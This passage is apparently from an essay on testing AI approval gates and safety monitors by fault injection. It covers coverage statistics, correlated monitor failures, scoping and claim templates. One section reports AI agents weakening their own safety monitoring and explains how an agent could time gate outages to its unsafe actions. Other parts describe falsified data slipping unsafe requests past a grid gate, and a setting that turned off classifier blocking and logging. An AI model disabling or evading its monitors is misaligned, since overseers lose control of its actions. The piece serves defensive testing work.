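Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, demonstrate this with a tiny program that prints "Hi". It runs for eight processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so there are 128 combinations of time and place for a bit to flip. Of these, 48 spoil the output, so coverage is 62.5%. They then added four instructions at the start that do nothing. This raised the number of combinations to 192 and coverage to 75%, although the number of failures was still 48.

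The same thing happened with real protection in one of two test programs. Adding checksums and duplicate data raised coverage in both programs, and in this one it rose from 87.1% to 98.8%. But the protected version took about 32 times as long to run and used almost twice as much memory, which gave bits far more opportunity to flip. The number of ways to fail rose from 85.5 million to 502 million, making the program more than five times as likely to fail. In the other program, the protection worked, and the number of ways to fail fell by a factor of about 1,600.

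Schirmeier and colleagues therefore compare estimated numbers of failures. If *F* of *N* sampled faults cause a failure and there are *w* possible faults in total, the estimate is *w* × *F*/*N*. The ratio of the new design's estimate to the old one's is below 1 if the new design is better. *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks* (2014) also prefers counts to percentages, because protective code adds new moments at which an attack could succeed.

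The ratio assumes that every possible fault is equally likely and that a run almost never has more than one. This is reasonable for stray bit flips but not for an approval gate, where an expired password is much more common than an inverted verdict. For the gate, a tester can multiply each fault's field rate by the chance that it causes a failure, and add up the results. Suppose the old gate calls the monitor once per action, a new gate calls it four times, and 1% of calls go wrong. A fault causes a failure 20% of the time in the old gate and 10% in the new one. Per 1,000 actions, the old gate has about 10 faults and 2 failures, and the new one has about 40 faults and 4 failures. The new gate therefore fails twice as often, even though each fault is half as likely to cause a failure.

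### Random, guided and weighted sampling

If a tester picks faults at random from a complete list, the share that cause failures estimates the share in the whole list, but most of the faults picked may be harmless. A guided search uses knowledge of the system to pick faults that are likely to do damage.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, DriveFI, which tests self-driving cars in simulation. DriveFI tracks the car's safety margin, which is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. A statistical model, trained partly on runs with random faults, predicts how each possible fault would change that margin. DriveFI then injects the faults predicted to reduce the margin to zero or less. In one case, another car changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2.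 A fault at that moment raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 and caused a crash.

In three driving scenarios, DriveFI picked 561 faults in under four hours, and simulating them took another 54 hours. Of the 561 faults, 460 (82%) led to a hazard. The faults it picked were only 0% to 0.36% of the possible faults, depending on the scenario. The 82% measures how well the search finds hazardous faults. Reading it as the chance that a random fault is dangerous would overstate that chance by a factor of several hundred.

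Jha and colleagues also report that about 5,000 random injections over several weeks found no hazards, while guided search found 460. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of guided search, because the random tests covered other kinds of fault, including 2,400 bit flips in graphics processors in different scenarios. The 460 hazards came from a list of about 295,000 possible faults, and 5,000 random picks from that list should have found about eight.

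Guided searches also have different strengths. *GlitchLab* (2026) compares methods for finding settings that disturb a physical chip. The method that found a fault first wasn't the one that reproduced it most often, and the number of hits didn't reliably show which method explored the widest range of settings. A search that keeps finding the same weakness in an approval gate will have a high hit rate but may miss other weaknesses.

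Weighted sampling can concentrate on risky faults and still estimate how common failures are. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, apply it to bit flips in neural networks that classify images. Flipping the same bit can barely change one number and hugely change another, so they group the numbers into ranges where a flip has a similar effect. Each range gets a risk score *r* between 0 and 1, based only on how much the flip changes the number. The number of injections in a range is proportional to

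*W* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)),

where *W* is the share of numbers that fall in that range in normal use. Common ranges and those with uncertain outcomes therefore get the most tests. Afterwards, they multiply the measured failure rate in each range by *W* and add up the results, which removes the effect of having tested some ranges more than others.

On one small network, this method took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and over seven hours for an earlier method. Bires and colleagues had also run all 9.4 million possible injections in their test, so they could check the estimates, which stayed within the planned margin of 1 point and had smaller errors than the earlier method's. The risk scores don't have to be accurate, but they shouldn't be overconfident. The estimates got worse when the settings put nearly all the tests into a few ranges.

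When one experiment stands for a group of equivalent faults, it is easy to forget to weight its result by the size of the group, a mistake Schirmeier and colleagues warn about. In their example, four of eight experiments fail, but the true failure rate is 26%, not 50%. Each experiment stands for seven of the 108 possible faults, so the four failures represent 28 faults, and the 52 faults outside the groups are harmless.

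For an approval gate, a tester could group actions by how close their scores are to the threshold. Suppose 5% of unsafe actions score just above it and 95% score well above it. The tester shifts the scores slightly and runs 500 unsafe actions from each group. The gate lets through 200 of the close ones and 5 of the others. The raw failure rate is 20.5%, but weighting each group by its share of unsafe actions gives 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3%. The weights should come from recent records, because if close scores became twice as common, the estimate would rise to about 5%.

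## What the results can and cannot show

A sweep can most easily show that a weakness exists. If the monitor returns no score and the gate lets an agent delete the backups, the gate can fail in that way, however rare the fault is in service. One run is enough to show this if the gate always behaves the same way. A language-model monitor sometimes changes its verdict for no visible reason, so the tester needs repeated runs with and without the fault. Showing that a weakness doesn't exist takes far more work, because even 300 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate near 1%.

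A sweep can also show that one gate handles the same faults better than another, but which gate is better may depend on the mix of faults. Say Gate A handles 99% of missing scores but only 50% of scores that are plausible but wrong, while Gate B handles 90% of both. If nine faults in ten are missing scores, Gate A handles about 94% of all faults and Gate B handles 90%. If only half are missing scores, Gate A handles about 75% and Gate B still handles 90%. Gate A is better only when missing scores make up more than about 82% of the faults. A gate that handles every type of fault better than another is the better gate whatever the mix.

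Coverage also depends on the mix of faults. If fault type *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the faults and the gate handles a share *c*ᵢ of that type, overall coverage is the sum of *w*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ over all types. A coverage of 95% therefore means that the gate handles 95% of the faults in this fault model, in these proportions.

A breaking point, such as the corruption rate at which retries stop helping or the interval between faults at which they outpace recovery, is specific to the copy of the gate that the tester ran. If the monitor takes twice as long to restart on a busy live server, less frequent faults will be enough to break the live gate.

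### From coverage to failures per year

Operators mostly want to know how often the gate will fail in service. The calculation is short:

uncovered failures per year = faults per year × (1 − coverage).

At 95% coverage, 10 faults a year give 0.5 uncovered failures and 1,000 faults give 50. The sweep supplies only the coverage.

Injecting more faults narrows the estimate of the share that go uncovered, but it does little to show how often faults occur in operation. If 25 of 500 injected faults go uncovered, the 95% interval for the uncovered share is 3.4% to 7.3%. An operator who knows only that the gate has between 10 and 1,000 faults a year can then expect between 0.34 and 73 uncovered failures a year. If unlimited testing confirmed the share as exactly 5%, the range would still be 0.5 to 50.

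Counting only the faults that staff notice underestimates the total, because faults the gate fails to handle are often silent. A sweep can help correct this. Suppose 60% of injected faults raise an alert and get handled, 35% stay masked and 5% cause a silent failure. If staff receive 24 such alerts in a year, the gate probably had about 40 faults (24/0.6), of which about two caused silent failures. This estimate works only if real faults occur in roughly the same proportions as the injected ones.

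An operator can sometimes avoid estimating the number of faults. If one uncovered failure a year is tolerable, a gate with 95% coverage is good enough for up to 20 faults a year. Staff may be able to say with some confidence whether there are more or fewer than 20, even if they couldn't give a specific number.

Harm depends on what agents do while the gate is broken as well as on the number of failures. At 100 unsafe proposals a month, a silent failure that lasts 4.2 days, the average detection time in Paul and Nandy's incident reports, exposes the servers to about 14 unsafe actions. A crash noticed in 12 minutes, the average for crashes in those reports, exposes them to about 0.03. Two gates with the same coverage and the same number of faults could therefore differ in risk by a factor of about 500.

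### Putting coverage into a risk model

Nuclear engineers can use a figure for coverage even when they don't know everything else, because they need one for probabilistic risk assessments, which combine the failure rates of a plant's parts to estimate how often it would have an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid for the University of Virginia's work partly to find out whether fault injection could provide that figure. The NRC's *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012) applies the method to two commercial instrumentation and control (I&C) systems, set up as four-channel reactor protection in which any two channels can shut the reactor down.

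The researchers also built a tool that generates realistic sensor readings from a simulated reactor, including readings for accidents such as a large break in the cooling system. The accident readings serve the same purpose as unsafe proposals in a test of an approval gate.

When the study came out, risk assessments didn't model instrumentation and control systems at all, so even a rough coverage figure was worth measuring because the alternative was no figure. According to the study's foreword, measures of reliability exist for digital hardware, but procedures for evaluating hardware and software together are not well defined, and fault injection "may reduce" the uncertainty about software. An approval gate consists almost entirely of software and settings, and nobody publishes failure rates for misplaced exemptions as manufacturers do for chips. AI developers therefore have to guess the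 part of the calculation that nuclear engineers can look up.

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) is stricter about what simulated results mean. It proposes simulating an AI system's decisions across many possible futures and permitting only policies whose risk stays within set limits. Every result is conditional on the scenarios, interfaces, values and thresholds that the tester declares, and the paper makes no unconditional claims about real-world frequencies. It also separates finding failures from estimating how likely they are. Testers may seek out dangerous scenarios, as DriveFI's guided search does, but they must calculate any reported risk for a declared set of scenarios.

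Duffey's example shows how much a declared assumption can matter. A simulated system starts in normal conditions and, at each of 20 steps, has a 2% chance of switching permanently to bad conditions. Duffey ran an aggressive policy and a cautious one 200,000 times each. The aggressive policy exceeded the loss limit in 7.8% of runs and the cautious one in 2.0%, with 95% intervals of about ±0.1 percentage points.

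Those figures follow almost directly from the 2% chance that conditions turn bad at each step. With the payoffs Duffey chose, the cautious policy breaks the limit only if conditions turn bad at the first step, a 2% chance. The aggressive policy breaks it if they turn bad within the first four steps, a chance of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If the true chance per step were 1%, the figures would be 1.0% for the cautious policy and 3.9% for the aggressive one, both far outside the intervals. The comparison between the two policies depends much less on the chance per step, since the aggressive policy is riskier whatever that chance is, and about four times as risky when it is small.

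The nuclear engineers and Duffey disagree less than they may seem to. A coverage figure can go into a risk model as long as the model shows the assumed number of faults next to it, so that anyone who doubts that number can replace it. Neither the engineers nor Duffey would support a single yearly failure rate based on a sweep alone.

### Faults nobody listed

A sweep tests only the faults that someone thought to include in its fault model. thezvi raises the same problem about Anthropic's risk assessment, which considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. One of Anthropic's main claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient". thezvi disagrees, arguing that having an answer to eight named threats means much only if they work like a held-out test set, a set of examples that the designers didn't see while they built the defence. Otherwise, the developer has prepared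 for those eight threats, and its defence may perform quite differently against one it didn't list.

If the designers see the fault list and fix the gate until it passes, coverage on that list approaches 100% but is little evidence of how the gate handles other faults. A tester can withhold half of the list. If the gate handles 98% of the faults the designers saw and 80% of those they didn't, the 80% is the better guide to how it will handle unexpected faults. Each withheld fault can be used for only one such test, because the designers will then fix the gate to handle it.

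Two teams can also estimate how many faults are missing from both lists. If one team lists 40 faults and the other lists 30, with 20 in common, together they have 50 different faults. The estimated total is 40 × 30/20 = 60, so about ten are missing. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious faults and miss the same strange ones.

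The best way to address this gap is to list errors, where possible, instead of their causes. An expired password, a crash and a full queue all leave the decision rule without a score, so one test of a missing score covers all three, as well as causes nobody has imagined. Each connection between two parts can fail in only a few general ways: the message can be missing, late, stale, malformed or wrong. A list of errors is therefore much easier to complete than a list of causes. It is still incomplete, because one cause can break several connections together and "wrong" covers an enormous range of content.

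The coverage estimate should be wider to allow for faults missing from the list. If 10% of real faults are unlisted and the gate handles 95% of the rest, overall coverage could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. For 1,000 faults a year, that means between 45 and 145 uncovered failures. The 10% is a guess, but leaving it out assumes that no faults are unlisted. Anthropic made a similar allowance when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but raised it because of uncertainty.

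### Design errors

Fault injection may not reveal a flaw in the approval gate's design. For example, the gate's policy might forbid deleting backups but not changing the schedule so that no new backups are made. The gate would then approve the schedule change even with every part working as intended. Because it would approve the change with or without an injected fault, comparison with a golden run would not reveal the flaw.

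*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes TwinGridShield, a gate for electricity grids that tests each of an AI agent's proposed actions on a model of the network before releasing it. The gate released no unsafe actions in its developers' main tests, but they point out that this confirms only that it follows its own rule. When the model overstated the capacity of the power lines by 20%, the share of unsafe actions the gate accepted rose to 30%.

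A designer's assumptions are numbers and rules, so a tester can corrupt them too and see how wrong they can be before the gate becomes dangerous. For the approval gate, the tester could remove one policy rule at a time, or assume that the monitor catches fewer unsafe actions than it did in its accuracy test. Fault-free runs can also reveal design errors if someone other than the policy's author labels the actions. If that person labels the new backup schedule unsafe and the intact gate approves it, the tester has found one before injecting any faults. Neither method finds a mistake that the designer and the labeler share.

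### Simplified simulations

Few operators would let a tester corrupt the gate that guards their live servers, so most sweeps run on a copy. The copy usually has fewer users and less traffic, and is reset before each run. The language model's responses may be recordings, as in Xu's experiments, and the agent may follow a script. TwinGridShield's model of the grid omits voltage limits, and the paper leaves outdated network maps and hostile inputs for later work.

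Duffey treats this as a separate risk and asks testers to check whether the simulation reproduces past failures. For the approval gate, a tester could apply the settings from past incidents to the copy and see whether it gives the same wrong verdicts. If eight out of ten incidents recur, the other two should show something that the copy lacks. Duffey also asks testers to test how much the results change when the main assumptions change.

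When a simulation has had little of this checking, its results give a bound only if the tester knows the direction of the error. Without that knowledge, Duffey's reading of such results as bounds under stated assumptions is too generous. A copy with little traffic may make the gate look better than it is, because the monitor never times out, while a copy on a small, slow server may make it look worse. A copy with both problems doesn't give a bound in either direction.

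A few runs on the live system, with a second block behind the gate, can show that the simulated copy is inaccurate, though they are too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose the copy predicts that the gate will fail in 5% of runs with a certain fault. If the gate fails in 9 of 60 live runs, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of 5% would produce nine or more failures in fewer than 1 in 200 sets of 60 runs.

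### Common causes

Designers often add monitors so that one can catch what another misses. Let three monitors vote on each action, each missing 5% of unsafe ones independently. The majority is wrong when two or three miss:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. Now add a shared cause, such as an outage in the evidence feed, that makes all three miss 1% of the time. The failure rate becomes

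0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725 = 0.0172,

or about 1.7%. More than half of all failures now come from the shared cause, and improving the monitors has only a limited effect.

| Design | Unsafe actions the majority misses |
|---|---|
| Three monitors, each missing 5%, no shared cause | 0.7% |
| The same monitors with a 1% shared cause | 1.7% |
| Each monitor's own misses halved to 2.5%, same shared cause | 1.2% |
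| Five monitors missing 5% each, same shared cause | 1.1% |

However many monitors the designer adds, the rate never falls below 1%.

Testing the monitors separately would hardly reveal the problem, since each would appear to miss about 6% of unsafe actions instead of 5%. Giving all three the same actions reveals it much more clearly, because independent monitors would all miss the same action about once in 8,000, while the shared cause makes all three miss about one in 100. This test finds a shared weakness in judgement, such as a kind of command that all three misread. It won't find a fault that hasn't happened yet, such as the expiry of a shared password, so the tester has to inject it. Even then, the sweep shows only what happens when the password expires, and the 1% chance of a shared failure has to be estimated from other evidence.

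Nobody knows how far AI safeguards share causes of failure in practice. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same kind of calculation to ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. Dung and Mai also compared seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions, such as a developer's unwillingness to make the sacrifices that safety requires, affect several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, so it gives a reason to look for shared failures in approval gates but doesn't estimate how common they are.

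Dung and Mai also conclude that a less reliable safeguard can be more useful if it fails for different reasons, and this applies to monitors. If a monitor misses 5% of unsafe actions, adding a second one that misses the same actions achieves nothing. Adding one that independently misses 20% cuts the share that both miss to 1%.

Monitors built by different people can still have correlated failures. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write their own versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, partly because everyone found some parts of the problem hard.

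Xia's experiments provide the most direct evidence, since they involve a gate that checks an agent's proposals. The agent asks to let solar installations send more power into a simulated local grid, and the gate checks whether the voltage would stay within limits. Both use the same estimate of the grid's condition. When an attacker falsified the data behind that estimate, a gate with a standard check for bad data approved 95% of unsafe requests because it had the same wrong information as the agent. A second gate that also used voltage readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker didn't control, approved 3.1%.

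The second gate added protection but also rejected 22% of safe requests, all within 1% of the voltage limit. Xia deliberately tested requests close to the limit, so the gate would probably reject a smaller share in ordinary use. Checking the four new readings separately let through 8% of unsafe requests, compared with 32% when Xia mixed them into the shared estimate, at the same rate of false rejections. For the approval gate, this suggests looking up the agent's permissions on the server itself and comparing them with what the evidence feed supplied, instead of adding them to the feed.

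The 3.1% result also holds only for its fault model. Xia later designed attacks specifically for each gate, and 20% of unsafe requests got past the separate check even after Xia had repaired a weakness that these attacks exposed. The separate check still did far better than the mixed estimate, which let through 78%.

### Faults that depend on the supervised AI

Everything so far assumes that faults arise regardless of what the agent is doing, as they do in a computer chip. But an AI agent can affect the systems that supervise it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A random schedule of faults doesn't represent this well, even if it includes the right fault.

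Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, and the gate is down for 100 of the 10,000. If the outages are unrelated to the agent's behaviour, about one unsafe action gets through. If the agent's own work brings the gate down just before its unsafe actions, as many as 100 could get through. Protection availability is 99% in both cases. The number of unsafe actions that get through depends on the chance that the gate is down when an action is unsafe, which a sweep with random faults does not measure.

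The best response is to prevent the agent's account from changing the monitor, the decision rule, the log or the alerts. Most faults in them should then again be independent of what the agent does. A tester can check this restriction by requesting each such change from the agent's account and confirming that the system blocks it and notifies someone. The sweep should include these checks as a separate set of tests, all of which the system must pass.

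If some connection remains, the tester can assume the worst and calculate the failure rate as though the fault were present whenever the agent proposed something unsafe. The figure will be pessimistic for a well-behaved agent, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of how the agent will behave. However, it covers only faults on the list, and a more capable agent may find one that isn't there. A result from one agent therefore needs rechecking when the operator installs the next.

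Xia's tests with Claude models as the agents are somewhat encouraging. The models often compared the grid estimate with the meter readings without being required to, although a misleading note or a wrong record could still lead them to approve unsafe requests. A gate outside the agent's control blocked nearly all of those requests. When the gate was an optional tool, the models used it in 93% to 100% of cases, and making it compulsory didn't reduce the number of violations. The remaining violations were the gate's own mistakes. However, these agents had no evident reason to avoid the gate, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an agent with such a reason would behave.

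### Whether a sweep would have found the Anthropic outage

The contractor flag is a fair test of the method because it is a real fault in an AI safety mechanism. A sweep of the classifiers alone would have missed it, since the classifiers worked. A sweep on Anthropic's ordinary products would also have missed it, since their traffic did reach the classifiers. Even a sweep on the contractors' platforms would have missed it if the requests were harmless.

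A sweep would have found the outage only if it had included those platforms and sent known-bad test cases through them from an ordinary contractor's account. Five cases would have been enough, because a working classifier that catches 95% of them would miss all five only about 3 times in 10 million, provided the misses are independent. Running them weekly would have revealed the gap after about 2.8 million exchanges instead of 133 million.

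The flag was already set, so those cases would have gone unblocked before the tester injected anything, and the fault-free control runs would have exposed it. Injecting the flag on a healthy platform would instead have shown Anthropic that a single setting could turn off both the blocking and the logging. Someone might then have asked where else the setting was in use, but the injection would not have answered that question.

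The red-teamers' requests didn't serve as such a test, because a test case needs an expected result as well as harmful content.

Probably no one would have put the platforms in scope, either. Anthropic's February report had overlooked them, and a test plan based on the same view would have missed them too. The omission affected the company's conclusions as well as its tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from the very low it originally published.

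A safer way to set the scope is to start from everything that can reach the model. The model's servers have to count requests to run, and the classifiers can count the requests they check. If the servers count 400,000 more requests a day than the classifiers, some traffic is skipping the classifiers, and testers can detect this without guessing which platform it comes from. As with the gate's log, the two counts must come from separate records.

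Publishing a safety mechanism's scope also helps. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, explains which requests the company's monitoring covers. For some requests, the system can block a conversation from continuing. For others, it can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically. A third type isn't covered, although other safety checks still apply. "OpenAI monitors its models for misalignment" would therefore be true of the first two groups but false of the third. Test results from the first group would also overstate the protection if applied to the second.

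### A template for the claim

A claim about a gate should name the system, the fault and the result, and claim nothing beyond them. The full claim needs more detail, but a short version for an invented test of an approval gate with a backup monitor could be: "When its main monitor returned no score, version 12 of the gate let through 8 of 400 unsafe actions on the server-maintenance platform." Calling the gate "98% reliable" would leave out the fault, the platform and the fact that every test action was unsafe.

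| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System and scope | Version 12 of the approval gate, on the server-maintenance platform only |
| Fault model | The main monitor returns no score for the action under test, so the gate asks the backup monitor. All other parts work |
| Runs | 400 different unsafe actions and 400 different safe ones, once each with the fault and once without. The fault took effect in all 800 faulty runs |
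| Oracle | Labels that two people wrote before the test, and the servers' own record of the commands they ran |
| Result with the fault | The servers ran 8 unsafe actions (2.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.0% to 3.9%). The gate held 20 safe ones (5.0%, interval 3.3% to 7.6%) |
| Result without the fault | The servers ran 2 unsafe actions (0.5%). The gate held 12 safe ones (3.0%) |
| Assumptions | The test server was as busy as the live one. The agent can't change either monitor |
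| Not tested | Faults that affect both monitors, evidence that is plausible but wrong, and all other platforms |
| Failures per year | No figure, because nobody has measured how often the main monitor fails to return a score |
| Expiry | When the gate, either monitor, the platform or the supervised agent changes |
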